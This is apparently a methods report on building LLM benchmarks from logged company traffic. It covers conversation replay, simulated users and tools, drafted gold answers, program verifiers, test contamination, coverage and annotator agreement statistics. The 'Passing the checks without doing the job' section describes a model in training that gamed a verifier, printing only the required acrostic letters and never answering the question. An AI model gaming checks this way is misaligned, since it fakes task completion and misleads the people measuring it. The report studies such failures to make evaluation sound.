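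Williams and colleagues sample user messages uniformly at random, so a conversation with ten user messages is ten times as likely to supply a test as a conversation with one. When they applied the method to WildChat, they instead replayed the last reply in each of 100,000 conversations, which gives every conversation equal weight.

Replayed conversations look much like real ones to a model. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, against 5.4% of the real ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations.

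However, the old model wrote the earlier replies, so the test may put the new model in a situation it would not have created. For example, the new model might never have asked for a photo. The replay software may also differ from the live service, for example in how its search tool works. A company can check for such differences by replaying the old model on its own logged conversations. If the results differ from the live ones by more than chance would explain, the replay setup is at fault. Williams and colleagues ran this check and found that the setup caused more of their largest forecasting errors than the old conversation histories did.

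Replay also cannot show whether the user would have accepted the new reply, corrected it or given up. Luo and Gao (2026) explain in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* that playing back the user's next logged message does not solve this problem. A logged "yes" or "that one" may make no sense if the new model has asked a different question. At Meta, they instead have a language model play the user, with a fixed goal and a set of facts. Before using it to test an agent, they check that it sticks to its goal and persona, writes comprehensibly and behaves consistently.

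The evidence on simulated users is mixed. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with real people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate could change by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for real users.

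A company that uses a simulated user should therefore keep the same one for every candidate model, and should not expect the same success rate with real customers. Many companies may not need a simulated user. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates, but they were counting bad behaviour in single replies. A company that wants to know whether customers eventually get their refunds has to test whole conversations.

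### Requests that call live tools

If the kettle application gave the model a refund tool, every test run could pay the customer again. T-Tech's in-house BFCL avoids this problem because it never runs the real tools, most of which have no offline substitute. It only compares the model's proposed calls with accepted ones, using different matching rules for fixed values and free text. Tsymboi and colleagues dropped about 28% of the sampled requests because annotators could not agree on the acceptable calls or the answer was entirely free text.

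This method is safe and repeatable, but it tests only one step at a time. If the model looks up the customer's order, the test ends before the order record comes back. A request from later in the same task can test the next step. But that request starts from the steps the old model took, so the method cannot show whether the new model would recover from its own mistake.

#### Running the task in a container

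Testers can rerun a coding request in a container, an isolated software environment that can be reset after each run. They load the code as it stood when the user asked for help, let the model change it and test the result. *SWE-Together* (2026) does this with recorded coding sessions and adds a simulated user, who can interrupt the agent or stay silent.

Restoring the old code and everything it depended on isn't always possible. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at Meta, where the code sits in one huge repository. Services such as code search follow the latest version and keep little history, and some tools expire after 30 to 365 days. The team therefore starts from today's code and undoes only the change the developer accepted. The new model receives the developer's original prompt, and tests that failed without the change determine whether it succeeds.

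Over time, other edits conflict with undoing the original change and more of the old tasks stop working, so the team has to keep collecting new ones. The team obtained 132 tasks with usable tests from tens of thousands of candidate changes.

The model may also be able to find the answer if a prompt refers to the accepted change by its number, since it can look up that number in the version history and read the solution. Jha and colleagues remove such prompts instead of blocking the lookup tools, because blocking them would disrupt normal work.

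Lv and colleagues rebuilt workspaces from the evidence in each OpenClaw session and rewrote the requests to make sense on their own, whereas Jha and colleagues kept developers' words unchanged. Rewriting lets a benchmark keep requests that depend on earlier context, but it can make them clearer than what users normally type. The table shows how many items were left after each stage.

| Stage | Items left |
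|---|---|
| Logged calls to the model | 450,766 |
| Sessions | 110,170 |
| Sessions that used tools | 76,155 |
| After cleaning and removal of repeated attempts | 40,713 |
| High-quality cases | 6,995 |
| Cases that a program could score | 5,260 |
| Candidate tasks | 414 |
| Final tasks | 281 |

Only 7% of the sessions that used tools led to a case that a program could score. Lv and colleagues report that the final tasks nevertheless preserve the original distribution, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of at most 0.0448 bits on task type, number of user turns, number of available tools and number of tool calls.

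The divergence of 0.0448 is larger than it looks. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance used for T-Tech's samplers, which here is 0.21, about the same as in the three-template example, where the largest service's share fell by 20 points. The four measures also do not show whether a task depended on a private service, a password or a graphical interface. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that their process is more likely to remove or simplify such tasks.

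Simplifying a task can turn an impossible test into an easy one. If a request needs private credentials, unavailable hardware or a real deployment, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) forbids replacing the goal with a more convenient one. The remaining tasks stay true to what users asked for, but the benchmark does not measure performance on the excluded work.

#### Simulating the tool with another model

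When a company cannot run or copy a tool, a second language model can read each call and write a response the tool might have returned. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees using Codex. One session can involve hundreds of calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

They gave the simulator four aids:

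- The original session lets it return the logged result when the new model makes the same call, and reproduce failures such as a lost connection.
- A container with the code from the time of the session lets it run commands that need no network or other outside data.
- A searchable database of calls and responses from other sessions shows it what a tool's output normally looks like.
- Read-only access to network services lets it check what a live call would probably have returned.

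The original session is less useful when the new model takes very different steps. The database matters because documentation contains little about how a tool behaves in practice. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), tools simulated from documentation alone returned generic errors, and adding recorded behaviour roughly tripled two measures of similarity to the real responses.

### Testing whether simulated tools look real

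Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulator was by using a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 to tell real runs from simulated ones. They gave it the start of a session and two continuations in random order. One was the logged original, and the other came from a new model working with simulated tools. The discriminator picked the simulated run as the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four.

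The target is 50% because a discriminator that finds no difference can only guess, and half of its guesses will be wrong. A higher rate would not be better, because if the discriminator mistook the simulated run for the real one 80% of the time, the simulation would still differ consistently from real tools, perhaps by returning tidier output.

A result near 50% could also come from a poor discriminator, since random guessing would give about 50% with any simulator. The 11.6% result counts against that explanation, because it means the discriminator spotted the unaided simulations 88.4% of the time. It could still have missed subtler faults, especially since GPT-5.4 also ran the simulated tools and may not notice the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The 49.5% average could also combine some obvious fakes with others that looked more convincing than the originals.

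Another check is whether the model behaves the same way with simulated tools as with real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own Codex traffic with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates "just about" within the error bars of the real rates. This check is more directly useful to a company than judging whether the tools look real, because the company needs them to produce the right scores.

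A model that simulates a tool can return the right message but get the data wrong. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the data it held and a call to it, and asked them to predict the tool's message and the changes to its data. When a call changed nothing, the models almost always predicted no change. When a call changed three to six values, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the exact message 76.5% of the time but got all the data right only 8.5% of the time. A simulated refund tool with this fault could report success and then show the wrong balance several calls later.

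That comparison was a strict test, because the models worked without step-by-step reasoning and a single wrong value made a prediction count as wrong. Still, small errors add up over a long session. If a simulator gets each call right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has only a 13% chance of completing 200 calls without an error. Running the code in a container avoids this problem for any part of the system that the company can copy, so the simulator has to supply only the rest.

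*Gecko* (2026) measures how much simulating tools affects the final verdict. An LLM judge correctly recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones. Its accuracy on failed runs was 87.5% in both cases. Simulation of this quality would make a model look slightly less successful than it is.

*Firefly* (2026) uses a more cautious simulator, which reuses recorded outputs where it can. Of the responses that reached the agent, 78.9% were exact copies of real ones. If a call differs in meaning from every recorded call, the simulator returns an error. This keeps invented data out of the test, but a new model can get an error for a sensible call that was never recorded. The scores may then favour models that work in the same way as the one that produced the recordings.

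### Drafting and approving gold answers

T-Tech needed gold answers for classification and information extraction, which make up about 63% of its traffic. Tsymboi and colleagues had an open model, Kimi-K2.5, draft the answers and asked annotators to check each one. The annotators accepted 97.7% of the classification drafts and 85.2% of the extraction drafts without changes.

These figures measure how often people changed a draft, not how often a draft was wrong. A reviewer who sees a plausible answer first may accept it even though she would have written something else. The risk is greatest with borderline cases, such as a message that is partly a complaint and partly a request for information.

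The number of errors left in the gold answers depends on how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 80% and never change a correct draft. They changed 2.3% of the classification drafts, so 2.9% would have been wrong to begin with and 0.6% would still be wrong after review. They changed 14.8% of the extraction drafts, so 3.7% would still be wrong. If they caught only half the errors, 2.3% of the classification answers and 14.8% of the extraction answers would still be wrong.

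A company can estimate the share of draft errors that reviewers catch by planting known errors in some drafts, provided these are about as hard to spot as natural ones. It can also ask a second group of annotators to answer a random sample without seeing the drafts. If the two groups disagree more often than two groups working without drafts do, the drafts are probably influencing the reviewers.

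The remaining errors will favour some models. A candidate that repeats a mistake made by Kimi-K2.5 gets credit, while one that answers correctly loses a point. The company should be especially careful when a candidate comes from the same family as the drafting model or was trained on its outputs.

#### SmartSearch's questions and answers

SmartSearch also has gold answers. For each question they wrote, the annotators identified one wiki page that answered it, and they excluded questions that needed evidence from several pages. A Qwen3 model then drafted a gold answer from that page, and the team extracted from the answer the separate claims that the LLM judge checks for. Annotators reviewed the answer and the claims and corrected any errors.

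Having a single source page for each question makes scoring much clearer, but the questions are not a sample of traffic. Every question has an answer in the wiki, so the test doesn't cover how a model responds when the wiki has none. It also leaves out questions that require combining several pages, which real users may often ask. Annotators who know the page may also borrow its wording, which makes the page easier to find. A SmartSearch score is therefore useful for comparing models on a defined search task, but it does not estimate how often employees' searches succeed.

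The models being tested can use two tools, one that searches the wiki and one that answers questions about a given page. Both tools only read the wiki, so they can run safely during the test. But someone may edit a page between runs, so a fair comparison needs a saved copy of the wiki.

### Keeping test items out of the training data

A company that trains on its own logs can easily train on its test items by accident. About 20% of the data for the general part of T-pro-2.1's training came from T-Tech's platform, and Tsymboi and colleagues sampled it the same way they sampled requests for the in-house Arena. They held the test items out of this data and used MinHash to remove training requests that were too similar to them.

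T-Tech also removes duplicates at the level of the template, because removing exact copies would not have been enough. In the three-template example, the test set has 90 support tickets, which leaves 8,010 tickets from the same template for training. Nearly all of them contain a different customer message or order number, so a search for exact copies would find almost nothing. Yet a model trained on them could learn the template's categories and preferred output format, and would then score well on the 90 test tickets.

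How strictly to separate the training and test sets depends on what the company wants to measure. If it removes every training request that shares a template with a test item, the score measures how well the model handles applications it has not trained on. This matters at T-Tech, where new applications appear constantly. But the deployed model will also serve applications it trained on, and it may do better on them. To estimate its performance on these applications, the company needs a second test set with new requests from templates in the training data. Reporting the two scores separately would show how much of an improvement carries over to new applications.

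T-Tech trained the instruction-following and function-calling parts of its model only on synthetic data, which further limits the chance of memorised test items. The training and test requests still come from the same company and are similar in subject and style. The 2.8 points that internal data added to the in-house Arena score may therefore reflect real learning about T-Tech's work, but they do not show that the model would improve as much at another company.

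Removing duplicates works only for training data that the company controls. If it sends its test requests to an outside provider's model, it should check whether the provider may keep them for training. Jha and colleagues reduce this risk by regularly replacing their tasks with ones that date from after the models' training cutoff. Gold answers need at least as much protection as the requests, since a model trained on them can score well without being able to do the tasks.

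## When can a program check the answer?

A deterministic verifier is enough on its own when someone can state the requirement exactly, the program recognises every acceptable answer, and any answer that passes has the quality the company wants. The 80-word limit in the kettle example is exact and easy to check, but the check covers only length, so a reply that just says "No" would pass.

A program can fail good answers that it doesn't recognise and pass bad answers that meet its criteria. The table gives an example of each mistake for five common kinds of check. The unit-test example assumes the shop has asked a model to write code for calculating refunds.

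| Check | How it works | Good answer it may fail | Bad answer it may pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Compares the output with a gold answer | "Damaged goods." with a full stop | A wrong category, if the gold answer has the same mistake |
| Schema check | Checks the JSON fields and their types | An amount stored as text, which the shop's software can read anyway | A $25 refund for a $40 kettle |
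| Constraint check | Tests one rule, such as a word limit | An 80-word reply, if the program counts a dash as a word | An empty reply |
| Unit tests | Run the model's code on chosen inputs | Correct code whose function has an unexpected name | Code that works only on those inputs |
| Structural matching of tool calls | Compares the tool and its arguments with accepted calls | A lookup by email address, if annotators listed only lookups by order number | A refund of the right amount with a nonsensical note to the customer |

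An automatic check makes the same mistakes on every run, so repeating the test does not average them out. The mistakes can also affect one model more than another. For example, if a check rejects any category name followed by a full stop, a model that always adds a full stop will score zero even if it sorts every message correctly.

### Matching short answers

The usual fix for the stray full stop is to normalise answers, or remove unimportant differences before comparing them. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) does this in a benchmark for web agents, which browse copies of websites to find information or order products. Its programs ignore capitalisation, accents, extra spaces and Markdown formatting, and treat "thirteen" as 13. They also match only whole words, so an answer of 100 doesn't pass when the correct answer is 10.

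How far to normalise depends on where the output goes. If the shop's software accepts only the exact text "damaged goods", an answer with an added full stop should fail. If a person reads the category, the same answer should pass.

Ishmam and Marino also tested the checks. For each task, a language model drafted a check, three correct answers with different wording and three wrong answers that were nearly right. Another model then looked for answers that the check would wrongly accept or reject. The finished check had to accept the gold answer and the correct examples, and reject the wrong examples and the gold answers to other tasks. They also looked for faults that were common across the checks. For example, a check that forbids the word "polyester" will reject the correct answer "cotton, not polyester". They corrected five gold answers in the process.

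The finished programs agreed with an LLM judge, GPT-5.1, on all but one of an agent's 768 runs (99.87%). The agent had been given the expected outcome and a human-edited plan for each task, and the judge passed 757 of its runs. A program that passed everything would therefore have agreed with the judge 98.57% of the time. The comparison shows that the programs recognise correct answers well, but it includes only 11 failures for testing how well they catch wrong ones.

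For tasks like these, a program still has clear advantages over a judge. It costs almost nothing to run, gives the same verdict every time and isn't biased toward a particular model's style. It can also be more accurate. One task required three order confirmation codes in any order, and the judge marked a correct answer wrong because the codes were in a different order from the gold answer. A program that compares the codes as a set would have marked it correct.

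Programs do less well when correct answers can take many forms. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) collected over 1.3 million answers from more than 50 models and analysed those that were hard to verify. Some of the difficulties come from the question. If it asks for the simplest form of (x² − 1)/(x − 1), the gold answer is x + 1, but a program that checks whether two formulas are equivalent would also accept the original, unsimplified expression. In other cases, the gold answer lists several acceptable options, and a strict match requires all of them even though any one would be correct.

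The same team trained language models to compare an answer with its reference. Their largest model was right on 90.8% of the difficult cases, compared with 81.1% for GPT-4.1, but on only 84.1% in mathematics. These rates are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary answers, because the team had removed the cases on which simpler verifiers agreed. Such a verifier may suit a company that has gold answers but can't anticipate every correct wording. Like any other LLM judge, it needs validation against human labels.

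### Unit tests that fail good code and pass bad code

A program can check code by running it against tests, but audits of coding benchmarks have found many faulty tests. In SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 programming tasks discussed earlier, the developers who originally fixed each problem wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works equally well may fail.

In 35.5% of the 138 tasks that OpenAI audited, the tests required details of the original solution that the task description left out. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description didn't specify, and a further 5.1% had other faults. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution without a function of that name fails with an import error.

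The 59.4% total overstates the fault rate for the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a model often failed. But the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, had previously estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

An audit that starts from failures will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too lenient produce passes, which people have little reason to investigate. OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 tasks, checked for lenient tests. For 9.4% of the tasks, lenient tests were the problem that human reviewers chose most often. The figure from OpenAI's automated review was 4.1%.

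The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks. A company checking its own verifiers should therefore have people review a sample of passes as well as failures.

#### What test-passing code gets wrong

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with software maintainers' judgments. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the contributions that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

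Half overestimates how often the tests are wrong about whether the code works, since maintainers also care about other qualities in code. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and they date from mid-2024 to late 2025. The result still shows that passing the tests is a much lower standard than being ready to use.

Some code that passes its tests is incorrect. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) attributes 36.4% of the certainly incorrect fixes it found to faulty extra changes in the program's behaviour. Tests written for the original problem can easily miss these changes.

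*SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens test suites in two steps. It first adds tests for relevant code that the existing ones never run. It then generates incorrect fixes that pass all the tests and adds tests to reject them. A company can apply the second step to any verifier by asking a model to write bad answers that pass, then changing the verifier to reject them.

However, extra tests can reject valid alternatives as well as catch faults, as Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a review of 33 studies and audits. In one of the studies, 45 of 177 correct fixes used different code from the developers' own. A new test based too closely on the developers' version could reject such fixes. Each new test should therefore also run against several correct solutions that work in different ways.

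The software that runs the tests can also be at fault. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing the PHP programming language in which the repaired version helped judge its own tests, so a faulty repair could corrupt the results.

### Turning users' instructions into programs

Few companies have ready-made tests for the instructions in their prompts. T-Tech generated them for its in-house IFEval with a method called AutoIF, in which a language model writes the checks and two filters remove the unreliable ones. For the kettle request, the process would work as follows:

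1. A language model reads the prompt and lists rules that a program might check, such as "the reply has at most 80 words".
2. It writes several small programs to check each rule, along with test cases whose correct verdict it states. One case might be a 79-word reply that should pass, and another an 81-word reply that should fail.
3. Every program runs on every test case. The pipeline discards test cases on which most programs disagree with the stated verdict, and then discards programs that do badly on the remaining cases. This is the cross-validation step.
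4. In the back-check, a model reads each surviving program and describes the rule it enforces. If the description differs too much from the original rule, the program goes. This should catch a program that counts characters instead of words.

Tsymboi and colleagues made their training data with a Russian version of the same pipeline, which they describe in more detail. They generated eight programs per rule and three test cases per program. They kept a test case only if at least half of the programs gave the expected verdict on it, and a program only if it was right on at least half of the remaining cases. They also dropped any rule left with fewer than three programs or fewer than five test cases. Of 72,000 distinct rules, 50,000 passed cross-validation, and 43,000 of those also passed the back-check.

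Cross-validation removes isolated mistakes but can keep common ones. Suppose five of the eight programs count a dash as a word. A test case with an 80-word reply that contains a dash should pass, but only three programs will pass it. The pipeline will then discard the correct test case and keep the five faulty programs. This could happen often, because the same model is likely to repeat a mistake.

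Russian is also harder to check because the form of a word depends on its role in the sentence. A check for *посылка* ("parcel") will reject a reply that uses *посылку*, the form the word takes as the object of a verb. Tsymboi and colleagues adapted the pipeline to Russian because English verifiers don't handle such differences.

About 33% of the sampled prompts made it through the pipeline. There are about 1,800 verifiers for 1,000 prompts, so the average prompt has fewer than two, although a logged prompt may contain many more instructions. A model can pass such a prompt while ignoring any instructions the verifiers don't cover.

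### Passing the checks without doing the job

T-Tech also uses an LLM judge to score requirements that a program can't check, such as tone, role and forbidden subjects. The next table compares the two kinds of score. In the first column of results, a model passes a prompt only if it satisfies every programmed check.

| Model | Prompts with all checks passed | Individual checks passed | Judged requirements |
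|---|---|---|---|
| T-pro-2.1 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-32B (reasoning) | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| T-Pro-2.0 (reasoning) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| T-Pro-2.0 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

T-pro-2.1 passes every programmed check on nearly as many prompts as the much larger Qwen3-235B, but trails it by 8 points on the judged requirements. T-Pro-2.0 with reasoning is 21 points behind T-pro-2.1 on the programmed checks but level with it on the judged ones. A company that looked only at the programmed checks would badly underrate T-Pro-2.0 on tone and similar qualities.

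Tsymboi and colleagues give overall scores of 0.85 for their model, T-pro-2.1, and 0.83 for Qwen3-235B. Both figures match the average of the first two columns, so they appear to leave out the judged requirements. Qwen3-235B is ahead in two of the three columns, and T-pro-2.1's overall lead comes entirely from individual checks.

T-Tech's training method helps explain the pattern. T-pro-2.1 started from Qwen3-32B, and part of its training rewarded it for satisfying programs much like the ones in the test. Its score for whole prompts rose by 13 points and its judged score by 6. Some of the 13-point gain may reflect skill at satisfying such programs more than improvement in following users' instructions.

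In an early training run, one prompt asked how many people in a random sample of 250 Americans would have allergies if one in five Americans does. It also required the first letters of the lines to spell "EXAMPLE". The model printed only those seven letters, each on its own line. That could satisfy a program that checks only the first letter of each line, but it doesn't give the answer, which is 50. During this run, the average reward rose while the answers became much shorter.

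T-Tech's solution was a second test of quality. A reward model, trained to estimate how good an answer is, scored each response that passed the programmed check. Responses that scored above the average of eight Qwen3-235B answers to the same prompt earned a bonus of 1, and the rest lost 0.5. A benchmark can similarly require an answer to pass both the program and an LLM judge. It is also worth running a few useless answers, such as empty text or a bare list of required keywords, through the verifiers to see how many pass.

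### Matching tool calls

For T-Tech's in-house BFCL, expert annotators started with 1,000 logged examples and recorded which tools, arguments and values would be acceptable in each. They classified each argument as constrained or free-text. Constrained arguments have values a program can compare, such as a number, a choice from a fixed list or text copied from the conversation. Free-text arguments contain natural language, and the program checks only that they are present.

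The matcher then checks up to five components: whether the model was right to call a tool at all, chose the right tool, and included every required argument, whether the call has a valid structure, and whether the constrained values are acceptable. An example passes only if every applicable component is correct. In the kettle case, a refund call with the right tool and amount but the wrong order number would fail.

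Scoring each component separately helps show where a model is weak. T-pro-2.1 passes 79% of the examples, up from 71% for Qwen3-32B. It gained 9 points on deciding whether to call a tool and 12 points on choosing the right one, but its score for constrained values hardly changed (0.80, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-32B). Every model scored at least 0.97 on structure, so that check no longer distinguishes between them.

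Because the matcher accepts any free text, it doesn't fail a reasonable message for its wording, but it also passes a refund with a note saying the parcel is lost when the kettle is broken. This matters for T-Tech because annotators had found that models often failed to fill in arguments in Russian. The matcher catches a missing argument, but it passes a free-text argument even if it is in English or invented.

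Tsymboi and colleagues acknowledge that the matcher does not measure the quality of free text, and they rely on the in-house Arena for that. But none of the Arena's four task types covers the text inside a tool call.

When a request needs no tool, the matcher checks only that the model replied in text, not what it wrote. Such replies make up a large part of the score. T-Pro-2.0 with reasoning passes 67% of all examples but chooses the right tool in only 53% of the examples where the matcher checks its choice. For the overall rate to reach 67%, more than a quarter of all examples must be text replies that passed with their content unchecked.

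*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, uses a program to compare identifiers exactly and a language model to judge free text against a set of criteria. It ignores extra steps that only read information, so an agent doesn't fail for checking an order twice. On 450 labelled runs, its verdicts agreed with the labels 98% of the time, and 99% of the runs it passed were real successes. This approach would catch the misleading refund note, but the company would have to validate the judge and accept that its verdicts may vary.

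### How filtering changes the benchmark

The in-house IFEval lost two-thirds of its sampled prompts, and the in-house BFCL lost about 28%. Losses on this scale can change which model scores highest.

Suppose 60% of a company's prompts ask for JSON and 40% ask for prose. Programs can check 90% of the JSON prompts but only 15% of the prose ones. A benchmark built from the checkable prompts covers 60% of the total, and 90% of it is JSON. Model A gives good answers to 95% of JSON prompts and 60% of prose prompts, while model B manages 90% and 80%. If the checks are accurate, A beats B on the benchmark by 91.5% to 89.0%, even though B gives good answers to 86% of all the company's prompts and A to only 81%.

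Reweighting by format would correct this only if the prose prompts kept are typical of those dropped, and they may not be. Prose prompts with a word limit are the easiest for a program to check, but a model that keeps to word limits may still write badly.

This kind of shift may have happened at T-Tech. Its in-house IFEval contains many rules about JSON fields, which Tsymboi and colleagues attribute to the nature of the company's requests. But such rules are also among the easiest to turn into programs, so the filter alone could have increased their share. Comparing the extracted rules before and after filtering would show how much each factor contributed.

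The loss is much smaller when researchers write the tasks. Programs can check 229 of the 231 goals in Ishmam and Marino's benchmark, because nearly all of them have definite answers. Users have no reason to phrase their requests so that a program can check them.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should come with an audit trail that includes audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. An internal benchmark should also report its coverage, the share of sampled requests that it kept. If c is the coverage and p is the pass rate on the kept requests, the pass rate over the full sample is between c × p, if the model fails every excluded request, and c × p + (1 − c), if it passes them all.

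| Benchmark | Coverage | T-pro-2.1's pass rate | Possible pass rate over the full sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house IFEval | 33% | 81% | 27% to 94% |
| In-house BFCL | 72% | 79% | 57% to 85% |

The true rates are probably not close to either limit, but the width of each range shows how much the rate depends on the excluded requests. The ranges are also calculated as if every answer that passed a program's checks were correct, so the company should report which requirements its programs don't check.

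Human reviewers can narrow these ranges by scoring a random sample of the excluded requests. If they scored 100 of the requests left out of the in-house IFEval and passed 60, the estimate for the full sample would be 0.33 × 81% + 0.67 × 60% = 67%, with a 95% margin of about 6 points. They should also score some of the retained requests, since they may fail answers that the programs pass.

Coverage also affects comparisons between models. On the in-house BFCL, T-pro-2.1 leads Qwen3-235B by 79% to 77% on the 72% of the sample that was checked, which is equivalent to a lead of 1.4 points over the full sample. If Qwen3-235B did just over 5 points better on the excluded 28%, it would have the higher pass rate overall.

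## How is agreement with human annotators measured?

Comparing an LLM judge's verdicts with human labels, as in the kettle example, is only useful if the labels themselves are trustworthy.

### Collecting the human labels

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers, recommends 30 labels from a domain expert over 300 from non-experts. For the kettle replies, experienced support staff would be a sensible choice. In the guide, experts first agree on written criteria, then label 30 to 50 answers as pass or fail and give a reason for each label. One expert is enough to start with, but the judge will inherit that person's biases. A second expert can reveal disagreements, and a third can break ties.

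The guidelines need to cover borderline cases. "Courteous", for example, could mean that the reply contains an apology, or that a customer would not feel dismissed. The reasons annotators write down show which meaning each had in mind. After revising the guidelines, the company should measure agreement on new answers, because annotators who have just discussed a set of answers will naturally agree about them.

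Annotators should work without seeing one another's labels or the judge's verdict. Chrome for Developers suggests saving time by having a model draft the labels for experts to correct. This is risky for a validation set because the drafts may sway the experts, as drafted gold answers can, and make the judge look better than it is.

At T-Tech, three annotators independently labelled each pair of responses, and Tsymboi and colleagues took the majority vote as the consensus label. If the options are "A is better", "B is better" and "tie", each annotator can choose a different one, leaving no majority. Someone, usually a senior annotator, then has to read the reasons and decide. The company should keep the individual labels as well as the consensus, because it cannot calculate agreement among annotators without them.

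### Why human agreement comes first

A judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret unless the company knows how often people agree with each other. Suppose every annotator gives the right pass-or-fail verdict 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators will agree on 82% of answers, and the majority verdict of three will be right on 97%. A fourth annotator of the same quality would match that majority on 88% of answers, and a perfect judge would match it on 97%.

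On a harder task, annotators might be right only 75% of the time. Two of them would then agree on 62.5% of answers, a fourth annotator would match the majority 67% of the time, and even a judge that was always right would match it only 84% of the time. A judge with an 84% match rate would therefore be slightly worse than a human annotator on the easier task but perfect on the harder one.

In both examples, the perfect judge matches the majority more often than two annotators match each other. Chrome for Developers therefore overstates the point when it warns that a judge cannot be more aligned than the people who built it, but the warning is still a good reason to fix vague guidelines.

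The kappa of 0.62 measures how well T-Tech's annotators agreed when sorting failures into categories, not when choosing between two answers. In their results table, Tsymboi and colleagues report only the pairwise judge's agreement with the consensus of three annotators. Without knowing how often the annotators agreed with one another on the same pairs, it is hard to tell how much room the judge has to improve.

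### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high by chance, especially when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own pass rate but assigned labels at random. For each label, the share of items one rater gave that label is multiplied by the other rater's share, and pₑ is the sum of these products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for below-chance agreement.

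The table shows two pairs of raters who each labelled 100 answers.

| Each rater's pass rate | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 88% | 82% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 44 | 6 | 6 | 44 | 88% | 50% | 0.76 |

In the first row, pₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. In the second, pₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76. Both pairs disagree on 12 answers, but when rater A fails an answer, rater B also fails it 40% of the time in the first pair and 88% in the second.

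If humans pass 90% of the answers, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but it catches no failures and its kappa is 0. Tsymboi and colleagues chose kappa over raw accuracy because the labels in their pairwise comparisons were similarly unbalanced.

Chrome for Developers advises teams to keep revising their guidelines until the experts reach a kappa of at least 0.61, a conventional threshold for "substantial" agreement. In the table, only the second pair reaches this threshold, although both pairs disagree on 12 answers in 100. A low kappa may therefore come from vague guidelines or from a sample with few failures, and reading the disagreements will usually show which.

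#### The dispute over Gwet's AC1

Some statisticians think kappa understates the first pair's agreement. Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1, which uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. For pass-or-fail labels, that estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' pass rates. For the first pair, the estimate is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.85. The second pair's AC1 is 0.76, the same as its kappa.

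Supporters of AC1 argue that raters who agree on 88 answers in 100 shouldn't get a poor score just because most of the answers are good. Critics reply that AC1 gives too much credit for agreement on the common label. The judge that passes everything has an AC1 of 0.89, which supports the critics' view. For a benchmark meant to find failures, kappa is the more useful warning here. A company that reports AC1 should put it next to kappa and the four counts, so readers can see how often the raters agreed about failures.

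### More than two grades or raters

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. In pairwise judging, however, confusing a win with a tie is a smaller mistake than picking the wrong winner. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Weighted kappa with linear weights counts a disagreement between "A is better" and "tie" as 1, and one between "A is better" and "B is better" as 2. Suppose two raters each choose A 40% of the time, B 40% and tie 20%, and they agree on 80 pairs out of 100. Ordinary kappa is 0.69 whichever labels the 20 disagreements involve. Weighted kappa is 0.79 if all 20 involve a tie, and 0.58 if the raters picked opposite winners in all 20. Squared weights penalise large disagreements more, so a report should state which weights it uses.

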